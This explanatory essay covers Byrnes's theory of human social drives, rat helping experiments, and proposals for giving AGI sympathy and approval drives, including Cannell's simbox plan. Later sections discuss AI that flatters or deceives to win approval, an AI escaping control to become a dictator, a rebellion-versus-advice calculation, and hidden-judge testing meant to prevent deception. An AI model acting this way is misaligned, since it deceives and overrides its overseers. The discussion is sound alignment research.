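In most AI research, an agent receives reward when something happens in its environment. Byrnes points out in *Social drives 1* (2025) that a person can also get reward from a thought. If someone realises an hour after hearing a puzzling remark that it was a compliment, they feel pleasure at that moment.

He uses the example of a spider to explain why this matters. Suppose a person sees a large spider and shuts her eyes. If punishment came only from the brainstem's detectors, it would stop when she shut them. The thought of a hidden spider would at first have a negative value V, because it resembles the sight of one. But the reward r would be zero, so the error δ would be positive and V would climb back towards zero. She would learn that a spider nearby is harmless as long as she can't see it. Predictors prevent this because they act before the reward is calculated.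 The thought of the spider triggers the reaction, which makes r negative, so V stays negative. A friend's suffering can therefore stay painful to think about even when the friend is in another country.

The same arrangement gives people a reason to look away. The easiest way to end the discomfort may be to stop thinking about the friend. Byrnes says people can also attend to someone's deformities instead of their face, so that they no longer seem like a person. Or they can decide that the person is an enemy or unimportant, or believe that the person is doing fine. He thinks people drift into all of these because it feels better, and he traces dehumanisation partly to this motive. He finds it more puzzling that anybody keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that anxiety can hold attention on a painful subject, and that people like to imagine others admiring their compassion.

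Sympathy can also misfire at full strength. People can feel it for teddy bears, and it gives them a motive to make unhappy people feel better against their will, for example by drugging someone's drink. Byrnes thinks the wish for approval usually outweighs that motive.

### Why eye contact produces a wish to be liked

Byrnes argues that the circuit for compassion can also produce the wish for approval, because it tends to be active when another person is thinking about the observer. On this account, the brain doesn't need a separate circuit to detect that the other person's pleasure is about the observer.

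Byrnes's main example is eye contact. He believes the brainstem has a detector for another person's gaze, which switches on the person signal and raises arousal. If the employee hears Zoe talking in the corridor, she may not know he is there. If she looks him in the eye, she is almost certainly thinking about him, and her feelings at that moment are often about him too. The circuit responds strongly to those feelings, so her warm smile brings him reward and her irritation brings punishment. After many such moments, he wants Zoe to be pleased with him as well as happy. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (2025), Byrnes describes the reward as strongest when each person is paying attention to the other.

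Other cues work the same way, such as somebody turning to face the observer or walking up and saying "hey". Detectors for this kind of attention probably evolved long ago, since a hiding mouse should run once a fox has turned towards it.

Byrnes used to think that people want approval in proportion to how much they admire the person giving it. He now thinks it depends on how much seems to be at stake with that person, as the arousal term implies. His nine-year-old son, for example, constantly tried to impress his parents but barely cared about a four-year-old who idolised him. In *I don’t think that theory [social status] explains quite as much* (2026), Byrnes argues that genes could not contain an instruction as specific as "seek status", and that the desire for status arises from cruder mechanisms.

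Even if one circuit produces both motives, some people are much more compassionate than vain, and others the reverse. Byrnes attributes this to differences in when the circuit operates. Someone who barely reacts to a voice across the room but does react to direct attention will get most of her social rewards when others are thinking about her, so she will mainly learn to want approval. Many autistic people, he suggests, react strongly to people at a distance but find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it, so they learn more compassion than desire for approval. He also predicts that people with generally low arousal should care more about status relative to compassion, but he has not checked this.

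He thinks the wish to be liked is innate, partly because children crave admiration very early, even where it gains them nothing. Most adults would also be more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks thinks well of them than that an obscure official does, even if the official could do more for their careers. These are informal observations, and people who learned as children to seek approval because it was useful might also come to want it from film stars.

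### The four drives

Byrnes sorts the circuit's rewards by whether the observer regards the other person as a friend or an enemy, and by whether that person is thinking about the observer. He gives the reward from each combination its own name.

| | The other person is not thinking about the observer | The other person is thinking about the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: the observer wants the friend to be happy and not to suffer | Approval Reward: the observer wants the friend to like and admire them |
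| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: the observer wants the enemy to suffer | Provocation Reward: the observer wants to pick fights with the enemy |

The signs in the formula give the same results. When a friend is angry with the observer, P is negative and F is positive, so the anger hurts. When an enemy is angry, both are negative, so the observer enjoys the anger.

The names refer to groups of situations in which the same circuit produces reward, and Byrnes does not claim that the brain has a separate part for each. He expects other social drives, including play, love, lust and loneliness, to have their own circuits. He also proposes a drive to feel feared, in which the observer gets reward when somebody else seems frightened or submissive. In his first version, this circuit would wrongly produce reward if a friend cowered before a bully who was also threatening the observer. He suggests fixing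 that by having the observer's own fear switch the circuit off.

A reader of *Social drives 1* questioned whether the scheme could explain why people envy friends they like, admire rivals, pity wounded enemies and feel guilty about things nobody will ever discover. Byrnes replied that envy is a kind of craving rather than a social instinct, as when seeing Sally drink juice reminds a child of the juice he can't have. He thinks the friend-or-enemy signal can flip within a second or two, depending on which aspect of a person one attends to, so somebody can condemn Genghis Khan's massacres and admire his leadership in the same sentence. He suggested that private guilt may persist because part of the brain still responds as though someone might find out. The reader found these answers sensible but said Byrnes seemed to be adding parts to the model as he went. Byrnes accepted that making up explanations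 to fit facts already known is a real danger, and described much of his reply as early brainstorming.

Another reader, commenting on *Social drives 2*, asked how approval could explain why people punish those who break norms. The reader argued that punishing a liar earns approval only where people already take it as a sign of honesty, so some other motive must have started the practice. Byrnes answered that it could begin with ordinary conflicts. If Beth pushes for sushi when Alice wants pizza, Alice starts to see Beth as an enemy and turns on her. Everyone then learns that people get angry at whatever they think is bad, so showing anger at a liar becomes a way to impress someone who values honesty. The reader found this plausible if Byrnes can explain how the friend-or-enemy signal changes.

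### Evidence from rats that help

Published research supports some parts of this account far better than others. Experiments on rodents have shown that small groups of cells in the hypothalamus organise innate social behaviour. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* also draws on research into visual detectors in the superior colliculus and supervised learning in the amygdala. Byrnes infers from this research that learned predictors link concepts in the cortex to innate reactions. The brief reading of another person's feelings and the compassion/spite circuit are his conjectures, and no experiment has tested them directly.

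The most relevant animal study, *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues, 2014), is about rats freeing one another. The researchers put a free rat in an arena with another rat shut in a plastic tube. Only the free rat could open the door, and it had 40 minutes to do so in each of 12 daily sessions. The researchers counted a rat as an "opener" if it opened the door on two consecutive days and at least three times in all. All the free rats were male Sprague-Dawley rats, and some of the trapped rats were from another strain, Long-Evans.

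| Trapped rat | Free rats that became openers |
|---|---|
| Sprague-Dawley cagemate | 6 of 8 |
| Sprague-Dawley stranger | 10 of 12 |
| Long-Evans stranger | 4 of 16 |
| Long-Evans cagemate | 5 of 7 |
| Long-Evans stranger, after the free rat had lived with a different Long-Evans rat for about two weeks | 8 of 12 |
| Sprague-Dawley stranger, when Long-Evans rats had raised the free rat | 1 of 8 |
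| Long-Evans stranger, when Long-Evans rats had raised the free rat | 5 of 8 |

Rats that had grown up among Long-Evans rats ignored strangers of their own strain, and living with a single Long-Evans rat was enough to make most rats help other Long-Evans rats. This resembles the friend-or-enemy signal in Byrnes's theory, which is set by experience and spreads from one individual to similar ones. It suggests that rats learn whom to help, even if the wish to help has an innate source. However, the groups were small and the differences were barely statistically significant. The fostered rats were also more anxious than the others, and the experiment had no control group of rats fostered within their own strain.

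Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues think the rats opened the door out of a rodent form of empathy, to end the trapped animal's distress. Others suspect that the rats wanted company. Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, trained rats to open the door before the test. The rats then opened it more often and faster for a cagemate than for an empty tube, which either motive would explain. Wan, Kirkman and colleagues (2021), in *Failure to Find Altruistic Food Sharing in Rats*, repeatedly let rats choose between sugar pellets and 30 seconds with a familiar rat. The rats worked for both, but the researchers could not reproduce an earlier finding that rats release a companion and share food with it. *In search of prosociality in rodents* (2024), a review, found that strain and familiarity made a difference in four of the seven studies that tested them. In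 one study, adolescent rats shared as much with unfamiliar strains as with their own, but adults did not.

Byrnes does not claim these results as evidence for his circuit. He notes that rats may squeak in a particular way when they are happy, and that an innate liking for the squeak would be enough to make them help. He also found no evidence either way on whether rats act out of spite, going out of their way to harm rats they dislike rather than just attacking them on sight.

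A second kind of experiment lets a rat choose whether to feed another rat without losing any food itself. Byrnes cites Márquez and colleagues (2015), whose rats helped a partner by choosing one arm of a T-shaped maze. *Rats prefer mutual rewards in a prosocial choice task* (Hernandez-Lallement, van Wingerden and colleagues, 2015) used two such mazes side by side. One choice fed only the rat that made it, and the other fed a partner as well. The rats chose the option that fed both rats more often than chance, and more often than when a toy took the partner's place. But *Exploring rodent prosociality* (2025) notes that this option also let the rat eat in company.

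Not all rats show this preference. In *Pro-social preference in an automated operant two-choice reward task* (2020), male rats on the whole preferred the lever that fed both animals, but females showed no overall preference, and neither did rats raised in a more complex environment. The rats helped less when helping put them at a disadvantage. In *5-HT1A receptor agonism in the basolateral amygdala increases mutual-reward choices in rats*, a drug that acts on serotonin receptors in the amygdala made rats choose to reward both animals more often. Byrnes places some of his predictors in the amygdala, but the experiment does not show what the affected cells compute.

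### Evidence from the hypothalamus and from people

Research on loneliness comes closest to the kind of circuit Byrnes proposes. Liu and colleagues (2025) found two groups of neurons in the mouse hypothalamus, one active while a mouse is isolated and the other when it is reunited with other mice. Together they regulate the need for contact much as other cells regulate hunger. This supports the general idea that the hypothalamus contains social drives with opposing cell groups, but not the compassion/spite circuit in particular. A lonely mouse may seek company without caring how its companion feels, and Byrnes assigns loneliness to a separate circuit.

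Byrnes said in a discussion of *Social drives 2* that, as far as he knows, nobody has found the friend-or-enemy neurons. The nearest idea in mainstream neuroscience is "social valence", the positive or negative value that an animal's brain assigns to another animal. The review *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence* proposes that social valence depends on the social setting, how long the animal has been isolated, its memories of others and its rank. Byrnes's friend-or-enemy signal would have to reflect many of the same influences.

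Human evidence is less direct. Sonne and Gash (2018), in *Psychopathy to Altruism*, compared research on callous criminal psychopaths with research on people who take extreme measures to help others. They concluded that emotional processing in the brain is heavily muted in psychopaths and enhanced in altruists, while the reward system shapes behaviour in both. They also describe an experiment in which volunteers gave money to strangers and then, in a brain scanner, watched a needle pierce a hand. People who gave more to poor recipients showed a stronger response in cortical areas that represent touch on one's own body. This fits the idea that people use circuits for their own feelings to register someone else's, but it is a correlation and does not show whether the signal reaches the hypothalamus.

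Byrnes attributes one kind of sociopathy to unusually low arousal, which in the formula would shrink every social reward. But muted emotion could just as well come from weak readings of other people's feelings, or from a friend signal that rarely turns on, and the studies that Sonne and Gash review do not distinguish between these explanations. Most of the research is also on criminals, and the usual checklist for identifying psychopaths emphasises antisocial behaviour, so the research is a poor guide to the high-functioning sociopaths who matter most to Byrnes's argument.

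### Experiments that could test the circuit

The reader who raised the awkward cases also proposed psychological experiments. In one, electrodes on the cheek and brow would show whether admiration and condemnation of the same rival alternate or overlap. In another, researchers would test whether stage fright grows with the number of faces looking at the performer. Byrnes doubted the experiments were worth doing. He could easily explain either result, because no one knows exactly what a volunteer is thinking or how facial expressions relate to signals in the hypothalamus. This makes the theory hard to refute by observing behaviour alone.

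Byrnes is more hopeful about anatomical research. Researchers could first find the cells in an animal's brainstem that detect members of its own species, then trace where their outputs go and study each destination as a candidate for the person signal. A connectome, a complete map of the brain's connections, would speed up the search. Byrnes thinks a mouse connectome is feasible within years, and that a human one may be feasible before anyone builds artificial general intelligence.

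Anatomical studies could identify candidate neurons, but researchers would have to switch those neurons on and off to confirm the circuit. If they silenced the person signal in a rat, the theory implies that the rat should become indifferent to a trapped companion's distress while still avoiding its own. If they activated the enemy neurons, the rat should find a familiar companion's distress rewarding and work to prolong it. If the rat only attacked, or only lost interest, that would count against the idea that a single signal can turn another's distress from unpleasant to rewarding, although Byrnes allows that rodents may have compassion without spite.

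Researchers could also test his account against the simpler one about squeaks by teaching a rat that a light means its companion is being fed out of earshot. If squeaks are the only source of reward, the light should lose its appeal once squeaks no longer follow it, just as the hidden spider stopped being frightening when no punishment followed. If the rat has a predictor that detects its companion's feelings, the light should stay rewarding.

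Researchers cannot do most of this in humans, and the human hypothalamus is hard to observe at work. In the interview *Understanding the control of instinctive behaviour* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2018), the neuroscientist Cornelius Gross explained that it is very small and that functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the usual way of scanning a working brain, cannot readily pick it up. fMRI measures blood flow, which takes seconds to change, in small blocks of tissue that each contain a great many neurons. If friend neurons and enemy neurons lay side by side, they could fall within one block and their signals would blur together. If the brain registered someone's feelings for only a fraction of a second, that activity would be hard to separate from whatever came next. The best evidence will therefore probably come from rodents, and Byrnes acknowledges that their social instincts may differ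 from ours.

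## How such drives could be put into an AI

In 2026, Byrnes spent four months studying how programmers could use his theory of the compassion circuit to build an AI. He published the results in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* and warned that many of the ideas were new to him and badly needed scrutiny.

### Which drives to keep

Byrnes would keep two of his four rewards, Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. He would leave out Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward, which make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and pick fights. Programmers could do this with one setting that keeps F above zero in the formula reward = P × F × A, where F is normally negative for an enemy. Suppose someone the AI has reason to dislike breaks an ankle, with P at −0.8 and A at 1. A human in the AI's place might have F at −0.5 and get a reward of +0.4. If the AI's F cannot fall below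 +0.1, its reward is −0.08, a mild punishment. Byrnes thinks sympathy for the victims and ordinary planning would be enough to make such an AI stand up to bullies.

Byrnes sees no alignment use for most other social drives, including play, lust, loneliness and the drive to feel feared. Some people say that an AI must love humanity. He answers that, as far as this is true, the engineering behind companionate love is not interestingly different from that behind sympathy and approval.

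Sympathy Reward would be dangerous by itself. It produces a wish for more pleasure and less pain in the world, and a powerful AI with only that wish might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Approval Reward works against this because it leads to pride, respect for other people's preferences and a wish to follow norms. Byrnes reasons that very strong sympathy would override these motives and very weak sympathy would do nothing, so some strength in between should work, though he doesn't know what it is.

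In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* (revised January 2026), Byrnes says that the circuits for compassion and spite are separable, so designers could turn spite down to zero and raise compassion above any human level. His *Notes* add that the friend rewards and the enemy rewards probably depend on different groups of cells in the hypothalamus, while Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward come from the same circuit in different situations. If so, removing spite would be easier than keeping sympathy without the desire for approval. Nobody has yet found the neurons that all of this depends on.

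A reader of the *Notes* doubted that designers could separate friendship from enmity. The reader expected the process that leads an agent to form alliances to also lead it to form rivalries, and a more capable system to increasingly resist attempts to remove the rivalries. This is plausible for strategic rivalry, since an AI that cares about two people in conflict may have to oppose one of them. But an AI can oppose someone without enjoying their pain, and Byrnes wants to remove that enjoyment.

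Byrnes takes a different side effect more seriously, that leaving a major emotion out of an AI could make it worse at reading people. In his theory, the brain reads other people's feelings with circuits that learned from its own feelings. An AI that had never felt spite, for example, might misjudge somebody who was gloating. Byrnes suggests keeping spite at a very low level, including it only during training, or giving the AI some other way to read feelings. He calls the situation "a bit of a mess" and says that in other social instincts the kind and unkind parts may be impossible to separate.

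### Concepts of emotion that code can read

Byrnes lists three things an AI would need. The first is a set of concepts for human emotions that the reward function can recognise. The AI's concept of sadness would be an unlabelled pattern inside a learned model, so programmers would face the same symbol grounding problem as evolution did. Byrnes considers three ways to solve it.

Programmers could copy the biology by giving the AI human-like emotions of its own and training predictors on them. These predictors would estimate other people's feelings, as in Byrnes's theory of the brain.

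Another method uses interpretability, the study of what the internal states of an AI model represent. The AI would watch many videos of people and form concepts of emotions because these concepts help it predict what people do next. Programmers would then find those concepts and label them. The AI would not need to feel spite to recognise it, which would remove the main objection to leaving spite out. But the programmers would have to decide whether to keep updating the labels as the AI learned, and Byrnes sees serious dangers in either choice.

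The last method is to build the concepts by hand, as many evolutionary psychologists think genes do for people. Byrnes suspects this idea is incoherent. A programmer can easily write a list of emotions, but the AI also has to know how each one relates to countless sights, sounds and situations, which it can only learn from experience.

Byrnes leans towards interpretability. He hesitates because updating the labels is a problem, and because he suspects the AI may need human-like emotions to become proud of the right things.

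### Attention to people and reward from them

The second ingredient is that the AI must use these concepts when it notices or thinks about a person. Byrnes can think of only one plausible way to do this, which is to copy the brain. Detectors for faces and voices would signal to the rest of the code when the AI was attending to someone, and ordinary machine learning can already supply such detectors. He would probably also make paying attention to people inherently rewarding for the AI, as he believes it is for humans. Human detectors seem to respond to appealing animals too, but his instinct is to tune the AI's detectors to people alone and rely on people's own wish to see animals treated well.

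Third, these thoughts must trigger reward. Video is enough for Sympathy Reward, because the AI can see that a character is happy or in pain. Video can't produce Approval Reward, because the people on the screen don't know that the AI exists. Mutual attention triggers Approval Reward most strongly, according to *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*, so the AI would also need live conversation. Somebody would give it a problem and say "great!" when it solved it.

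Live conversation would be a slow way to train a brain-like AGI. In *Two paths forward*, Byrnes estimates that computer chips operate about 10 million times faster than neurons. Even if programmers were 10,000 times worse than the brain at using parallel processing, the AGI could still run 1,000 times faster than a person and go through 20 years of experience in about a week. But 2,000 hours of back-to-back conversation would take 12 weeks, and developers might have to repeat the training many times. A company that required this would fall behind competitors that skipped it. Having ten copies of the AI talk to ten people at once and then merge what they had learned would help, but Byrnes would still keep conversation to a minimum and rely mostly on video, which programmers can speed up. He thinks people in Western industrialised societies overrate explicit teaching, and cites the anthropologist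 David Lancy, who found that it is rare in the transmission of culture.

People tend to imitate those they admire and adopt their values. Parents cannot choose whom a teenager admires, but programmers could label the characters in the videos as admirable or not, and have the AI's code recognise the people whose approval should matter to it.

### Pride and the imagined judge

Choosing whom the AI admires would not ensure that it earned their approval honestly. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes looks for a safeguard in human pride. He builds on an idea from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who wanted AIs that would do only what their supervisors would approve of. (IDA, or Iterated Distillation and Amplification, is Christiano's method for building them, which Byrnes thinks would not work very well.)

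An agent that tries to get a high rating from a human has a reason to deceive that human, because a successful deception would produce a high rating later. The researcher Abram Demski suggested that the agent should instead judge each plan by what the human would think of it now, before any deception. The human would object to a plan to deceive them, so the agent would reject it.

Byrnes thinks pride works this way in people. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, and Alex has come to take pride in being honest. He wants Hugh's approval and might be sure he could get it with a lie. But when he considers lying, he imagines how Hugh would react to the plan itself and immediately finds the thought unpleasant, which discourages him from lying. Byrnes accepts that Alex might lie anyway if other motives were stronger.

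An AI would consider too many plans for a human to inspect directly, since even a person living an ordinary life considers millions a year. It would need a learned substitute for the human judge, which might come to differ from the real person. The judge might also be unable to evaluate a plan that used scientific ideas unknown to any human. One commenter worried that nothing would correct an imagined judge whose opinions drifted away from what is good. Byrnes replied that the post contained no plan for alignment. He studies pride to learn how such a motive can work, as the Wright brothers studied soaring birds without building an aeroplane that looked like one.

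### Person-first and desire-first pride

Alex already takes pride in being honest when his story begins. In his *Notes*, Byrnes describes two ways someone might come to take pride in something, and he regards them as the ends of a spectrum. His example is Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur.

On the "person-first" route, Bob's friends or favourite celebrities admire wine connoisseurs. When he talks about wine, his friends are pleased, and their pleasure rewards him. Later, even when they are not there, he enjoys imagining how pleased they would be, and being a connoisseur becomes part of how he sees himself.

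On the "desire-first" route, Bob simply loves drinking wine. Byrnes suggests two mechanisms that could turn this into pride, and both could operate at once. In the first, Bob hears someone talk enthusiastically about wine. The subject already excites him, so he comes to admire the speaker, and then he enjoys imagining that this person would admire him too. In the second, Bob's own liking for wine influences his sense of what other people feel about his interest. Byrnes used to explain this as a false belief that other people share one's tastes. He now suspects a kind of cross-talk between thoughts, though he is quite uncertain. The difference matters because a highly intelligent AI would soon correct a false belief, and any pride that depended on it might disappear.

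Byrnes expects the person-first route to produce flattery. Programmers could make the AI want Hugh's approval, but they would have little control over what it learned to do to get it. Hugh might approve of one answer because it was honest and of another because it was pleasant. The AI would learn to pursue the only thing these occasions have in common, which is that Hugh was pleased. Seeming honest is also easier to learn than being honest, because Hugh's immediate reaction depends on how the AI comes across. The AI would end up with an ordinary desire for status and be ready to lie when lying won approval. Programmers might try to stop this learning after the AI had discovered honest ways to please Hugh and before it had discovered dishonest ones, but Byrnes doubts that the honest ways would come first.

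Byrnes has more hope for the desire-first route, which would start from a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. These feelings alone would not make an AI safe, since an agent with almost any goal benefits from understanding its situation. But if the AI also had human-like social drives, its love of understanding might develop into pride in being clear and honest with people, as Bob's love of wine developed into pride in connoisseurship. Byrnes thinks compassion can spread in a similar way. People learn that it is good to be around those who are kind to them, come to admire kindness, and then take pride in being kind themselves.

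Byrnes's main evidence is his own character. He has loved explaining things since childhood and is unusually anxious about being honest. He is hardly bothered when he annoys someone by disagreeing in public, if he is confident he is right, which suggests to him that approval is not his main motive. The reader who doubted that friendship and enmity could be separated replied that being confident you are right may include expecting your peers to agree eventually. If so, Byrnes might still be seeking approval, but from a later audience. One person's introspection can't settle this. Byrnes admits that familiarity probably makes him like the idea of an AI that resembles him, but he also thinks that people with this trait do a disproportionate share of the good work on AI safety.

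Byrnes acknowledges an obvious weakness in the plan. Someone who knew a lot about algorithms but nothing about people would never try to make an AI honest by combining a social drive with a love of understanding and hoping that the two would interact. Such a roundabout mechanism might well fail in new circumstances. But the human example might be one case of a simpler principle that researchers do not yet understand. Byrnes would like to find that principle, as well as a third route to pride in which programmers intervene directly in the AI's concepts.

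He would still include approval from real people, despite the risk of flattery. The AI needs an audience for its insights, and he believes wanting real people's approval also has good effects, such as respect for democratic fairness.

### An AI that wants to find the truth

Byrnes also asks which motives would be useful, and he applies three tests. Programmers must be able to produce the motive, the plan must sound reasonable enough that people will carry it out, and the AI must help, within months, to protect the world from a dangerous superintelligence built by somebody else. The last test comes from the scenario he plans for, in which several groups are close to building brain-like AGI. One group's safe AI could cure cancer without stopping another group from causing a catastrophe.

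Byrnes tentatively prefers a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It could read every book and website but not change them. It would try to understand what powerful AI will do to the world and how people could respond, and it would explain its conclusions to them. Byrnes says of the plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but he thinks every alternative he knows is worse. The plan does well on acceptability because the AI only thinks and talks. Even people who dismiss the risk of extinction might be willing to ask it for a forecast.

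The plan is weakest at protecting the world. Byrnes believes this will require some drastic and unwelcome action, and people may not believe an AI that says so. The AI might build credibility by being right about other things, such as forecasts or mathematics. It could also be wrong, since human truth-seekers with similar temperaments often disagree. Byrnes hopes researchers could give it a stronger desire for the truth than any person has, and more ability to find it.

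The AI would also need the right amount of concern for the future. With too much, it might escape and take charge, and with too little, it might spend its time on unimportant questions. Byrnes thinks a middle level is possible because some people seem to have it.

He has often criticised plans to have AIs do alignment research, but he considers this one different because people would have to solve most of the technical problem before building the AI, and the AI would mainly work on how to defend the world against other AIs.

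### Obedient assistants and manipulation

Many alignment researchers would prefer a "corrigible" AI, one that helps people with whatever they are doing and lets them correct it. Byrnes ranks this below the truth-seeker, partly because few users would ask such an AI to protect the world, though he concedes that some would. The motive is also hard to get right. A wish for approval leads to flattery or brainwashing. An AI proud of being helpful would flatter people too, because most people don't think it helpful to keep arguing after someone has suggested agreeing to disagree. Making the AI willing to keep arguing for what it believed would turn it into the truth-seeker.

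A corrigible AI must also avoid manipulating people, and Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) that nobody has found a reliable definition of manipulation. In ordinary thinking, he says, people treat a person's will as a cause with no causes of its own. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the act to Bob's will instead of Ahmed's. But everyone's desires have causes, including biology, circumstances and other people. The better an AI could predict people, the less this idea of manipulation would match anything in its understanding of them, and the less the idea might restrain the AI. People already tend to describe their own influence as inspiration or advice and to call influence manipulation only when they disapprove of it.

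Byrnes considers several proposed definitions. Max Harms, another alignment researcher, suggested as a stopgap that an AI should be penalised for any difference between what a person wants and what they would have wanted if the AI had done nothing. Byrnes objects that telling someone a plain fact can change what they want. Another proposal is that the AI should give people information and not care what they conclude. He finds this attractive but thinks it would make the AI useless for its most important task. To explain something new and difficult, a teacher has to notice the student's confusion and try to correct it.

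The lack of a definition of manipulation is also a problem for the truth-seeking AI he favours. Such an AI would deliberately try to change people's beliefs, and their desires would change as a result. The main protection against manipulation would then be the AI's pride in honesty, which is the part of the plan that depends on the least understood mechanism.

One commenter argued that a natural concept of non-manipulation must exist, because a general intelligence breaks large problems into smaller ones and would achieve little if the part working on one problem kept overwriting the goals of the others. Byrnes replied that people don't have such separate parts. Someone drying a sweater for a party keeps the party in the back of their mind, so they don't ruin the sweater with too much heat. An AI could likewise keep its supervisor's preferences in the back of its mind, but Byrnes regards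 this as a description of what designers want, not a method for achieving it.

Another reader proposed making the AI so averse to risk that it would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on taking over the world, an idea from William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. Byrnes replied with an example in which a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success, and a rival superintelligence destroys the AI if the rebellion fails. If the AI gives honest advice instead, it survives only if people follow the advice. Success by rebellion is at least as good for the AI as success by advice, and failure is equally bad either way. Honest advice is therefore the worse choice unless people are more than 50 per cent likely to follow it, however much the AI dislikes risk. The reader agreed that this was a flaw, but expected people to trust capable AIs enough to let them act without approval. Byrnes answered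 that an AI with that much freedom could take whatever it wanted and would not need a payment.

### An AI that acts by itself

The remaining major alternative is an AI that works out how to protect the world and does so without asking anyone. Byrnes is fairly confident that a capable AI with this motive could stop anyone from building a dangerous superintelligence. People might also accept the project, because "an AI that wants a great future" sounds appealing. But he expects the AI would escape human control and become a dictator, which he hopes would be benevolent and might eventually give up power.

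Byrnes ranks this option below the truth-seeking AI because it demands more of the programmers. The AI would develop new technology and perhaps modify itself, so it would move much further from the conditions in which its motives formed. It would also need an almost perfect idea of what is good, since it could build whatever future it wanted. Byrnes has no way to specify that future. His best suggestion is to give the AI modified human social instincts, with less spite and more love of truth, and then hope that it turns out well. He still considers the option partly because a truth-seeking AI might choose it anyway if it lost patience with its audience.

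### The missing pieces

All three methods of making emotions readable to code would benefit from a complete model of human emotions and moods, which does not exist. Byrnes thinks researchers might be able to produce one by mapping all the connections in a human brain and then doing a great deal of work to interpret the map. In the meantime, he hopes to learn something from research on personality.

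Byrnes also lacks a theory of why people's characters differ, which he plans to work on next. He believes that genes explain a large part of the difference, and compares them to settings in source code and an adult's character to the resulting trained model. Nobody yet knows which settings produce which character. A commenter who had looked into the question warned him that there is little research linking personality to genes or to the brain, and that he might find nothing. Even with such a theory, he would need a list of the plan's assumptions, a way to test each one, and extra protection against outcomes involving mass suffering.

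## Other proposals for building care into AI

Byrnes wants to work out the reward function behind human kindness in detail and write it as code. Other researchers share his aim but would copy less of the brain, or copy something other than its drives. The most complete alternative is *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, published in 2022 by Jacob Cannell, who runs a startup and writes about neuroscience and AI. LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment". A simbox is a simulated world, sealed off from the real one, where developers could raise AI agents and see how they treat one another.

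### Cannell's altruistic agents

Cannell thinks that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, already works much as the brain does, and he expects it to lead to AGI that resembles people. His standard for alignment is the most altruistic humans, not perfection. He argues that if evolution could roughly align brains with the goal of passing on genes, engineers can do better.

Cannell thinks an AI would learn what others value without special effort. An agent that grows up among other intelligent agents has to predict what they will do, and it cannot do this well without some model of what they want. To make the agent altruistic, designers would replace its own goals with a weighted average of the goals it attributes to everyone else. Cannell would give more weight to altruistic agents, and perhaps also to those the AI understands better.

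The replacement runs into the symbol grounding problem, because nobody can know in advance where or when the model of other agents' goals will form. Cannell believes evolution solved this problem with what he calls "correlation-guided proxy matching". A newborn has a crude face detector that responds to little more than a smiley face. As the baby grows, the cortex develops a much better representation of faces, which tends to be active at the same time as the crude detector. This overlap lets the brain find the learned representation and connect it to the inborn circuits. Reactions that once depended on the crude detector can then use the learned representation instead.

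Cannell explains love in the same way. People reveal their emotions through their faces, pupils, blinking and tone of voice, and inborn circuits in other people detect these signs. These circuits then lead the brain to its learned concepts of what others feel. People also use these concepts when they plan, so they can consider how someone would feel about an action before taking it. But the circuits have to be matched to the concepts during a limited period of development, in circumstances roughly like those in which the circuits evolved. Otherwise the matching can go wrong, as when a young bird imprints on a person instead of its mother.

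Much of this resembles Byrnes's short-term predictors, but Cannell would replace the inborn detectors with learned circuits, because he thinks it would be complicated to reproduce every sign of emotion. He would train a first generation of agents in a simulated world, find the circuits that represent other agents' goals, and extract them. The next generation would start with these circuits in place of the crude detectors a human baby has. Evolution could not do this because brains cannot pass learned circuits to one another.

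The agents also need a motive while they are growing up, before altruism takes over. Cannell gives them empowerment, which here means the ability to affect what happens next. Researchers usually define it as the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions A and the state S′ that follows:

empowerment = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

H(S′) is the uncertainty about the next state, in bits, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the agent's action is known. The maximum is taken over all possible probability distributions of the agent's actions. If an agent faces four doors that each open into a different room, its choice determines which room it will be in, and its empowerment is 2 bits. If all four doors open into the same corridor, its empowerment is zero.

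Cannell doubts that anyone can build an AGI without some motive of this kind. The real world seldom provides a clear reward, but more knowledge, resources and options help with nearly every long-term goal, a tendency called instrumental convergence. An agent that seeks options will therefore learn useful skills before it needs them. He believes most human ambition, including the pursuit of wealth and status, comes from this drive for options. He also attributes the fear of death to it, since a dead agent has no options.

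An agent with only this motive would accumulate power without limit. Cannell's agents would therefore start out selfish, build a model of other agents, and become altruistic by the end of their development, as proxy matching connects that model to their goals. He admits that the timing is delicate, because an agent that changes too early may learn too little or understand others too poorly to help them, and one that changes too late may already be powerful and selfish.

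The "or" in LOVE refers to a shortcut. Instead of learning people's particular goals, an altruistic agent could try to increase their empowerment and let them use it as they wished. Cannell considers empowerment a reasonable stand-in for anyone's long-term values, and easier to achieve. He cites an experiment by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, who independently arrived at a similar idea and showed that it works in simple environments. As he notes, their agents had no complex learned model of the world, so the experiment did not test the hardest part of his plan.

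### Tests in sealed simulations

Cannell thinks developers must test an AGI before they release it, and that they can do so safely only in a simulation, or "simbox". The simplest simbox could be a text adventure in which a language model describes the surroundings and the agents type commands. Later ones would resemble the game Minecraft, and the most advanced would be realistic fantasy worlds whose inhabitants have to cooperate and compete to survive.

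Panels of people would watch how the agents treated one another and score their altruism. Developers would then train narrower AI systems to predict these scores and so judge far more cases. The judges could also inspect the agents' thoughts. The agents would never receive the scores or know that anybody was watching. Cannell relies on this secrecy to prevent deception, because an agent cannot learn to please judges it knows nothing about.

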